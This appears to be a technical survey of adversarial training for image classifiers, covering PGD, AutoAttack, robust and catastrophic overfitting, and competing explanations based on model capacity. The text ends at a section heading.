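# Robust overfitting and limited model capacity in adversarial training

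## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and the meanings of capacity

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see, but a network that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly may mislabel most of the altered ones. Adversarial training is the standard defence. The network trains on adversarial examples instead of the original images, and an attack generates new ones against the network's current weights throughout training. Stronger attacks have since broken many rival defences, but adversarial training has held up, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) still described it as the most reliable defence known.

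Adversarial training has two persistent problems that seem to conflict. Networks with far more parameters than training images can fit an ordinary training set perfectly, but they often still misclassify a sizeable share of adversarial training examples. Meanwhile, a network's performance on attacked new images usually peaks partway through training and then declines, even as its performance on attacked training images keeps improving. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) named this decline robust overfitting. Explanations of both problems rely on the word "capacity", which different researchers use to mean different things.

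### The min-max objective and how PGD approximates it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, written as a list of numbers, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution of such pairs. θ is the set of the network's weights. The loss L measures how wrong the network is. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. δ is the change that the attacker adds to the image, and S is the set of permitted changes.

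In most experiments, S contains every δ that changes each pixel value by at most ε, called an ℓ∞ perturbation budget. The usual budget for small colour images is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between no brightness and full brightness. Some experiments instead use an ℓ2 budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

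The inner maximisation attacks the network by looking for the permitted change that raises the loss most on a given image. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that worst point. In practice researchers average over the training set, since they have no access to D itself. The formulation is attractive because it guarantees that no permitted change can fool the network where the inner maximum is small enough. But the guarantee depends on finding that maximum. The loss of a deep network has many local maxima in δ, and nobody has a practical way to find the highest one exactly.

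Mądry and colleagues argued from experiment that a simple search comes close to finding the worst point within the budget. For a handful of test images, they started a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points within the budget. The searches ended in different places but at very similar loss values, so they conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not find points with much higher loss.

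The search in question is projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it climbs the loss. One step looks like this:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The altered image after t steps is xᵗ. Backpropagation computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, plus or minus one, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, the step size α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range.

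If a pixel has the value 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, ε is 8 and α is 2, a search that starts from the original image moves the value to 102, 104, 106 and 108, as long as the gradient at that pixel stays positive. A fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point, and used twenty steps for their hardest test. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε.

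Each training update has two parts: PGD alters the images in the batch, and then the usual gradient step adjusts the weights on the altered images. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the inner maximum also gives a descent direction for the outer problem. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and adversarial training has neither, but its loss still fell steadily. Ten steps of PGD require roughly ten times the gradient computations of ordinary training. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The widest network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under the twenty-step attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8%.

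That trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy is the subject of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. One is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong without any attack. The other is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, where an attack can push them across. Their method, TRADES, minimises a sum with the same two parts:

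$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big\{L(f(X),Y)+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'\in B(X,\varepsilon)}L(f(X),f(X'))\Big\}$$

B(X, ε) is the set of images within the budget of X, and f(X) is the network's output. The left-hand term penalises wrong labels on unaltered images. The right-hand term penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on the worst image nearby, without using the label. The factor 1/λ sets the weight of the right-hand term. When Zhang's team raised this factor from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.64% to 84.92%, and accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack rose from 49.14% to 56.61%.

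### Measuring robustness: CIFAR-10 and AutoAttack

Most of the evidence on robust overfitting comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 input values.

Robust error is the share of images that a network misclassifies when a specified attack may alter them, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly. Both measurements depend on the attack. No practical attack is certain to find an adversarial example where one exists, so measured robust error is only a lower bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

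Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons why the usual PGD test overestimates robustness. The first is the fixed step size. If it is poorly chosen, the search stalls below the maximum loss, and extra iterations do not help. The second is the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero and eventually rounds to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying the network's logits (its raw class scores) by a large constant has this effect without changing any classification, so a network can look robust merely because its logits are large.

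Their remedies were a version of PGD that starts with a large step and halves it whenever progress slows, and a new loss. The new loss divides the gap between the true class's logit and the best rival's by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit, so that rescaling the logits leaves it unchanged. AutoAttack, the test that they built from these parts, runs four attacks in turn:

- the self-adjusting PGD on cross-entropy;
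- the same PGD on the new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes one after another;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a misclassification;
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This makes it stricter than any single attack, since attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. It also has no settings for a defender to choose. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks without random components and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one. In 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points, and one defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network fell three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so the conjecture about gradient attacks was only slightly too optimistic for that network.

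### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely does harm, because test error usually keeps falling or levels off even after the network has fitted every training image. Rice and colleagues found that this does not hold for adversarial training. They trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. They started the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped sharply to 43.2% just after the first cut, then climbed, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust training error kept falling. Error on unaltered test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so the overfitting was not visible in ordinary accuracy.

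They then repeated the comparison on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers; CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes; and the much larger ImageNet. The "best" column below shows the lowest robust test error at any point in training, and the "final" column shows the average over the last five epochs.

| Data set | Budget | Best (%) | Final (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
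| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows look the most dramatic and deserve the least weight. For these, Rice and colleagues continued the training of networks that another group had released, and the results were noisy: the final ℓ∞ figure has a standard deviation of almost nine points. Error on unaltered ImageNet images also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5% in the ℓ∞ case, so robustness was not the only thing to deteriorate. (The appendix gives the ImageNet ℓ2 budget as 3. The main table prints 76/255, which does not fit an attack that takes steps of 0.5.)

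PGD also overstates the robustness of all of these networks. When Croce and Hein tested Rice's CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 53.42%, compared with the reported 58%. Rice's CIFAR-100 network fell from 28.1% to 18.95%. Croce and Hein list only one checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, for each of these networks, so their figures don't show whether the gap between the best and final checkpoints widens or narrows under the stricter test.

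The timing of the rise in robust test error suggested that the learning rate was involved. Rice and colleagues tried four gentler schedules on CIFAR-10: many small cuts over 500 epochs, a linear decrease, a cosine schedule, and a cyclic schedule that rises and then falls. These smoothed the error curves, but robust overfitting remained, and all four had a higher best error than the abrupt cut. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding the problem, since its best checkpoint fell near the end of training, but extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final error worse. On SVHN, the error began rising before any cut, in the ℓ2 case after the ninth epoch. Those runs started at a learning rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after their first cut. A low learning rate therefore seems to matter more than the timing of the cut.

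The pattern is easy to reproduce. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and recorded the best robust accuracy at epoch 108. They found that the effect is mild at a perturbation budget of ε = 2/255 and grows as ε approaches 8/255. They still considered its mechanism an open problem.

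### Early stopping and its rivals

If robustness peaks early, one can keep the checkpoint from the peak, which is called early stopping. This accounted for much of the field's apparent progress up to 2020. TRADES had reported 43.4% robust error on CIFAR-10, which researchers took as a clear advance on plain adversarial training. That result came from a checkpoint taken shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES for a full schedule, its robust error rose to 50.6%. They then applied early stopping to plain PGD training, which reached 42.3% robust error on the same architecture and against the same twenty-step attack.

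Choosing the checkpoint that does best on the test set is cheating, though, because it uses the test images to make a training decision. Rice and colleagues instead held back 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and picked the checkpoint that was most robust on those. For an 18-layer ResNet, this checkpoint had 46.9% robust error on the test set, while the best checkpoint on the test set had 46.7%. Early stopping with held-back images therefore keeps nearly the whole benefit, and the only extra computation is for the attacks on those images.

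They also tested the usual remedies for overfitting on the same 18-layer network, tuning the strength of each. An ℓ1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, ended at 53.0% robust error. An ℓ2 penalty, which sums their squares, ended at 55.2% in the main table and 51.4% in the appendix, but only the larger figure agrees with the gap reported in the appendix. Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image, ended at 48.8%, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, ended at 49.1%. All of these are worse than the 46.9% from early stopping.

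Strong regularization stopped the overfitting, but by making the network worse on the training images too, until the training and test curves coincided at a poor level. Combining it with early stopping helped by no more than a few tenths of a point. The best checkpoints had a robust test error of 46.4% under the ℓ2 penalty and 46.3% under mixup. The one clear exception was extra unlabelled images, which lowered the best checkpoint's error to 40.2%.

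Early stopping keeps the network from before the decline but does not explain its cause. Research on *adversarial distillation* still treats the problem as open, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training. Researchers have proposed a growing number of causes. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites work on missing smoothness, particular subsets of adversarial examples, the stability of the training process, and the limits of what networks can express.

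### Catastrophic overfitting is a separate failure

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) gave the name catastrophic overfitting to a collapse in robustness that has a different cause from robust overfitting. In *Fast is better than free*, they replaced PGD with the one-step FGSM attack to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. When they started each FGSM step from the unaltered image, the resulting CIFAR-10 network scored 85.18% on ordinary images and 0.00% against a fifty-step PGD attack. Starting from a random point within the budget raised accuracy against PGD to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. A step of 16/255 brought it back to zero.

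In such a case, the network resists FGSM, the only attack used in its training, but nothing stronger. The random start does not always prevent this. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) showed that at a perturbation budget of 16/255, FGSM training with a random start reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

Catastrophic overfitting is also far more abrupt than robust overfitting. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches during FGSM training and found that robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two consecutive saves, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. In these experiments, the collapse came at epochs 19 to 21, long before robust overfitting normally begins.

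Rice and colleagues offered a practical way to distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, because the network's robustness vanishes there as well. No such check on the training images reveals robust overfitting, because the network has become better at resisting the training attack on them. The failure appears only on new images, under the same attack used in training. The two can also occur separately. With a shorter FGSM step of 7/255, Rice's team avoided catastrophic overfitting, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% at its best to 59.8% at the end. Robust overfitting therefore has to do with how adversarial training generalises, and a weak training attack cannot be the whole reason for it.

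### Three meanings of capacity

The simplest meaning of capacity is the number of parameters, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls nominal capacity. By this measure, modern networks are very large relative to their data. An ordinary image classifier for CIFAR-10 has well over a million parameters for 50,000 training images, so it is over-parameterised, meaning that it has more than enough parameters to fit the training data exactly.

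Representational capacity is the set of functions that a network can compute with some setting of its parameters, whether or not any training method would find that setting. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can assign any labels to n points with d input values each. For CIFAR-10 this is 2 × 50,000 + 3,072 = 103,072 parameters, a small fraction of what practical networks have. The proof covers only the labels at the n points, while adversarial training also depends on what the network does between them. Within a budget of 8/255, each pixel value can take up to 17 levels, so a single training image has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 altered versions, all of which should receive the same label.

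Effective capacity is what a network can reach in practice with a given training method, schedule and regularisation. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, made this precise. They define a learning algorithm A as a model together with its training procedure, for instance a named architecture trained for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. The effective capacity of A is then the set of functions h that A can produce from at least one data set:

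$$EC(A)=\{h \mid \exists D \text{ such that } h\in A(D)\}$$

The distinction became pressing because of the main experiment in Zhang's paper, which replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, so that a network could fit the training set only by memorising it. An Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level for ten classes. With the same settings, training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. Replacing the images with random noise did not prevent a perfect fit either. The experiment showed that gradient descent can make a network memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels. This counts against the idea that large networks generalise because gradient descent explores only a modest, well-behaved part of what they can represent.

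In the same work, AlexNet, an older architecture, fitted the random labels almost perfectly without weight decay (the ordinary ℓ2 penalty), reaching 99.82% training accuracy. With weight decay, it failed to converge on them. The architecture and the number of parameters were the same, but weight decay changed whether training could fit the labels, so the definition of capacity should include the training method.

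Arpit and colleagues followed this up and found that networks do not usually rely on memorisation. On real data, networks learn simple patterns first, and some images are easy from the first epoch regardless of the random initial weights. On random data, the images are more similar in difficulty. They noted that adding units and training for longer both raise effective capacity. They also measured how often a data point has a differently classified neighbour within a small box around it, which is nearly the same as measuring how often it has an adversarial example. Networks trained on random data had many more such points than networks trained on real images. Memorising arbitrary labels seems to draw decision boundaries tightly around individual points, and adversarial training tries to push those boundaries away.

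Their definition of effective capacity also applies to adversarial training, where the attack is part of the learning algorithm. A network may therefore have a much smaller effective capacity under adversarial training than under ordinary training, even with the same number of parameters. The random-label result does not show what a network can fit under adversarial training, because that experiment required the right output only at 50,000 fixed points. Adversarial training requires it throughout a region around each point, and the attack changes its examples every time the weights change. In Arpit's terms, early stopping lowers effective capacity because it cuts training short, while widening the network raises it. Yet in the experiments of Rice and colleagues, wider networks were more robust, while longer training made networks less robust.

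### Too little fitting and too much

Researchers describe the same networks in contradictory ways. Mądry and colleagues held that robust classification needs considerably more capacity than ordinary classification, because a boundary that keeps clear of a box around every image has to be more complicated than one that merely separates the images. Their experiments on handwritten digits supported this. The smallest networks could learn the task from ordinary images, but under PGD training they predicted one fixed class for everything. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial training loss. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* reports, in its survey of earlier work, that network size matters more for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy. On this account, adversarially trained networks underfit their data, even when they are large enough to memorise random labels.

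Robust overfitting suggests that the network has too much capacity rather than too little. Robust error keeps falling on the training images but rises on new ones, which is the textbook sign of a network that fits its training data too closely. Wei and colleagues attribute part of the decline in robustness to the network's strong ability to memorise training images along with their adversarial versions.

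Robust overfitting and limited capacity can occur together. A network may memorise some of its 50,000 training images and never fit others, and an average over all of them can hide this. A network may also have too little capacity under one training schedule and plenty under a longer one. But the two problems call for different remedies. If capacity is scarce, it makes sense to enlarge the network or to use its capacity on the images where it helps most. If the network fits too much, it is better to restrain it by smoothing its outputs or by keeping it from fitting the harmful images.

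## The view that large networks run short of capacity

The idea that robustness needs a larger network predates the discovery of robust overfitting. It goes back to Mądry and colleagues, who argued that a robust decision boundary has to wind between the boxes around the images.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proved that on some tasks a simple classifier can be accurate but only a complex one can be robust. Other researchers had suggested that robust classifiers take more data or computation to learn. In Nakkiran's first example, the label y is +1 or −1, and each of n input values equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. If n is large, the sign of the sum almost always gives the right label. With n = 100,000, the sum averages 2,000 in the direction of the true label and typically differs from that by about 316. But an attacker who may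 change each value by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000. Under this attack, every linear classifier fails on at least a fixed share of inputs, however large n is. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes the attack completely.

In Nakkiran's second example, one input value reveals the label, but by a margin small enough for an attacker to erase. The other values determine the label through a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can use the first value, while a robust one has to compute the function. He conceded that such a task is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggested that a more realistic version would use a function too hard for networks of a given size. It remained unclear whether photographs resemble either example.

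Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used limited capacity to explain robust overfitting in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. They noted that large networks fail to fit adversarial training data, and that the failure gets worse as the perturbation budget grows. They attributed this to an "overwhelming smoothing effect", in which adversarial training has to make the network's output nearly constant in a neighbourhood of every image. They believed this uses far more capacity than fitting the image alone. They argued that, late in training, images the network already classifies robustly take up capacity that vulnerable images need. Their method, GAIRAT, therefore gives vulnerable images more weight in the loss.

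### Training error that stays above zero

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured the shortage by running plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with networks of several sizes, including ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. Each run used a perturbation budget ε of 8/255 and lasted 100 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1 that fell to 0.01 at epoch 30 and 0.001 at epoch 60. They attacked each training image with ten PGD steps of size ε/4 from a random starting point, and used the same attack to measure robust error on the training images.

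None of the networks came close to zero robust training error, although ordinary training fits the same images completely. Adding many more parameters lowered the error only by a small constant factor. The paper plots the error curves but does not give their values.

In a second set of runs, they kept ResNet-18 and varied the perturbation budget from 1/255 to 16/255. Robust training error rose markedly with the budget. At 16/255, the network hardly reached zero error even on the unaltered training images, which surprised them. They repeated both sets of runs on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with a starting learning rate of 0.01.

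The experiments show that these networks, trained in this way, do not fit their adversarial training data. In the terms of Arpit and colleagues, this shows limited effective capacity, but not that the networks have too few parameters to represent a robust fit. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues wrote that near-zero error takes either a large number of parameters or enough epochs of training, but their experiments varied the number of parameters and kept training at 100 epochs. They also held weight decay fixed, although weight decay alone had stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels in the earlier memorisation experiments.

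Other experiments also found that networks did not fully fit their adversarial training data. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) trained Wide ResNets on several versions of CIFAR-10 and varied the width by a factor of sixteen. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising with width. On versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rose to nearly 100%.

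Labels can make a perfect fit impossible if two images of different classes lie less than 2ε apart, because their neighbourhoods overlap and no classifier can get both right throughout. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes is 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance. Neighbourhoods would overlap only if that distance were below 0.063 for a budget of 8/255, or below 0.125 for 16/255. So at either budget, contradictory labels do not cause the error that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

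In SVHN, by contrast, the closest pair is 0.094 apart after three faulty images are removed, less than the 0.125 that a budget of 16/255 requires. So no network, whatever its size, can fit every SVHN image at that budget. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported that adversarial training on SVHN always failed above 16/255, and attributed this to adversarial versions of different classes mixing.

A larger budget may also make the training problem harder to solve, whether or not the network could represent a solution. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) describes how both the budget and the size of the network affect the shape of the loss. Smaller networks, for instance, are more likely to end up with dead layers, which pass no signal on. Harder training would explain error that rises with the budget ε as well as a shortage of capacity would.

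### What the neighbourhood-volume formula measures

The step from unfitted data to a cause rests on a formula. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argued that the volume around each training image grows exponentially with the number d of input values, even when ε is small, and gave its size as

$$(1+\varepsilon)^{d}$$

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and ε is 8/255, so the formula gives 1.0314³⁰⁷², or about 1.6 × 10⁴¹. An ε of 1/255 gives about 170,000, and 16/255 gives about 10⁸¹. Numbers as large as 10⁴¹ make it seem natural that a network with a few million parameters would run out of capacity.

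But the formula gives the volume of a cube with sides of length 1 + ε, not the volume of the neighbourhood. The cube's volume is the factor by which the whole space of images would grow if every pixel's range were stretched from 1 to 1.0314. The neighbourhood is a box with sides of length 2ε, so its volume is (2ε)^d, or about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ of the space of images. The box contains up to 17^3,072 distinct images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. This number does grow exponentially with d, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues said, so their qualitative point holds even though the formula is wrong.

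The larger problem with such numbers is that they do not depend on the other images, which determine how hard the box is to fit. MNIST images have 784 pixels and the usual budget is 0.3, so the formula gives 1.3 to the power of 784, or about 10⁸⁹, which is 48 orders of magnitude more than for CIFAR-10. Yet the networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST under their strongest PGD attack, against 45.8% on CIFAR-10. Digits are easier to classify than photographs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of volume.

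Ding and colleagues "saturated" CIFAR-10 images, pushing pixel values towards 0 or 1 while leaving the picture recognisable. At a moderate level of saturation, robust accuracy after adversarial training rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. One possible explanation was that saturated images leave an attacker less room for changes, because the attacker may not push a pixel value below 0 or above 1. Full saturation shrank the average volume open to the attacker by a factor of about 2 to the power of 2,990.

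Ding and colleagues then let the attack go beyond the valid range, which gave every image a box of the same size again. If volume had caused the differences in robustness, this should have removed them or at least changed them a great deal. It did neither, so the team concluded that volume was not the cause.

Size can also mislead in the other direction, because a region that is enormous by one measure can be negligible by another. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) compares the boxes around the training points with the neighbourhood of the whole surface on which the data lie. When the surface has far fewer dimensions than the input space, the boxes cover a vanishing fraction of that neighbourhood. Neither the size of the boxes nor the fraction they cover measures how many parameters a network needs.

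### The boundary between neighbouring images

A linear classifier shows most simply that volume does not set the cost. It computes a score ⟨w, x⟩ + b, a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, and predicts the class +1 or −1 from the sign. The worst change that an attacker can make moves every input value by ε against the sign of its weight. Nakkiran's proof uses the resulting worst case, which with the constant b included is

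$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\big(\langle w,x+\delta\rangle+b\big)=y\big(\langle w,x\rangle+b\big)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the right-hand side is positive, the classifier labels the entire box correctly, so this one inequality covers all 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered images. For CIFAR-10 the classifier has 3,073 parameters, whether ε is zero or 8/255.

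The formula also shows why most of the volume hardly matters. If every weight is +1 or −1, the worst change within a budget of 8/255 lowers the score by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. A change drawn at random from the same box typically moves the score by about 1. Nearly all of the box is harmless to this classifier, and the harmful changes lie in a small region near one corner.

A linear classifier can only succeed if all the boxes of one class lie on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose class A has points at (0, 1) and (8, 9), and class B has points at (4, 3) and (12, 11). The diagonal line through (0, 0) and (1, 1) separates them, with A just above it and B just below. By the formula, it also separates the boxes around them as long as ε is below 0.5, and no other straight line does better. Boxes of different classes do not overlap until ε reaches 2, so for any ε between 0.5 and 2 a robust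 boundary exists, but it has to bend between the points.

Bending the decision boundary may take extra capacity, depending on how close the budget comes to the distance between classes. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) proved a version of this in *The Cost of Robustness* for networks that must fit any given set of points along with a ball around each, mainly for ℓ2 distance. The number of parameters needed depends on the ratio between the ball's radius and half the distance between the closest points of different classes. When the ratio is very small, robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting, up to logarithmic factors. In CIFAR-10, the ratio is about 0.3 at a budget of 8/255, measured in ℓ∞ distance.

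Yang and colleagues proved that a suitable boundary exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. These distances change slowly as the input moves, so no permitted change can flip the answer. The proof shows that a robust classifier is possible but does not establish how large it must be. Storing all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this classifier would take about 154 million numbers.

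A classifier with a winding boundary also need not be complex in the statistical sense. A family of classifiers is complex in this sense if it can label a large set of points in every possible way, and the size of the largest such set is the family's VC dimension. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) notes that a family can draw complicated boundaries and still have a low VC dimension. In its experiments, three small networks trained in the ordinary way had far simpler boundaries than that of a nearest-neighbour rule, which is much more robust. So ordinary training can produce boundaries that are too simple, but this does not show that the networks were too small for better ones.

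Robust accuracy depends on how the images are arranged as well as on the distance between classes. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy rises with this distance. They then constructed three versions of MNIST with the same distance, on which adversarially trained networks reached robust accuracies of 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6%.

### How guarded examples might crowd out attackable ones

A shortage of capacity would explain why training error stays high. To explain why test error rises, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues added a claim about how the network uses its capacity. They divided the training images by κ, the smallest number of PGD steps that makes the network misclassify an image. An image has κ = 0 if the network misclassifies it without any attack. Attackable images have a low κ, and guarded images have a high κ or are still classified correctly after all ten steps.

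They treated κ as a rough distance from the image to the decision boundary, but the approximation is good for only a few steps. With a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel value can reach the edge of the box in four steps. Later steps search within the box without moving farther out, so κ = 9 does not mean more than twice the distance of κ = 4.

They then tracked κ for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images over the 100 epochs of training a ResNet-18. The number of guarded images grew, jumped at epoch 30, when the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01, and then kept growing steadily. They argue that the guarded majority then dominates the updates, so training mostly reinforces what the network already knows, and the network learns little from the attackable minority, which matters most for placing the boundary.

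Limited capacity would explain why the network both underfits and overfits. On this view, it underfits because it cannot smooth the neighbourhood of every image, and it overfits because it uses its capacity on images that do little to improve robustness on new ones.

One objection is that cross-entropy should already prevent this, because it is small on images that the network classifies with confidence, so those images should have little influence on the weights. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues answered that adversarial training has a "blocking effect". Because the network trains on the changes to each image that raise its loss most, it learns to prevent large losses in general, and the size of the loss becomes a poor guide to which images matter.

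The count of guarded images is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is nearly the same measurement as robust training error. If an image survives ten steps of PGD, the network classifies it correctly under the training attack. An increase in such images therefore means that robust training error falls, which Rice and colleagues had already shown. The growth of κ within the attackable group adds some detail, but it does not show that one group takes capacity from the other. Testing that would require removing the guarded images, or reducing their influence, and seeing whether the network then fits the attackable ones better.

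The timing is also a problem for the capacity explanation. The number of guarded images jumps at the first cut in the learning rate, which is also when robustness on test images peaks. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with its first cut at epoch 60, plain adversarial training reached its best checkpoint at epoch 60 in four runs and at epoch 61 in the fifth. The jump therefore accompanies an improvement, and any harm must come from the slower growth that follows. Crowding out could explain why test robustness stops improving at that point. To explain the later decline, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues added that the decision boundary becomes more contorted around the training images once the learning rate falls.

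Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also found that a small network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers overfitted less severely than ResNet-18. If a shortage of capacity caused robust overfitting, one would expect the smaller network to overfit more. They also tested friendly adversarial training, which stops each attack soon after the network first misclassifies the image. With the earliest stopping it showed no robust overfitting, which they attributed to slower growth in guarded images. This explanation is consistent with crowding out, but a weaker attack also slows down everything else the network learns.

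*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that adversarial training of sufficiently large networks finds a low loss against the attack used in training. According to its discussion, extra capacity helps the training loss far more than it helps robustness on new data. If so, a lack of capacity is a plausible cause of underfitting but a doubtful cause of overfitting.

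### Later uses of the claim

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues presented GAIRAT in a talk at ICLR 2021, and other researchers soon took the shortage of capacity as a starting point. In *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) cite GAIRAT and repeat its claim that adversarial training uses a "tremendous" amount of capacity because of its smoothing effect. They also describe this effect as pushing decision boundaries far away from the training images. This version is easier to defend than the one about volume because it concerns the boundary, but it also leaves out how close the other classes are.

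Later experiments also suggest that larger networks help. In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) repeated the capacity experiments of Mądry and colleagues with a wider range of networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and again found that size affects both ordinary and robust accuracy.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) extends the claim to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. In a synthetic test with five model sizes, an attack raised the number of examples needed roughly in proportion to the square of its radius, and the increase was smaller for larger models. These results support the claim that capacity helps, but the experiment did not test whether smoothing uses it up.

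*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) starts from the opposite observation, that over-parameterised networks can reach almost zero adversarial training error and still generalise poorly. It then proves that, when the classes are well separated and the perturbation budget is suitable, infinitely many networks have both arbitrarily small adversarial training error and good robustness on new data.

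## Giving attackable examples more weight

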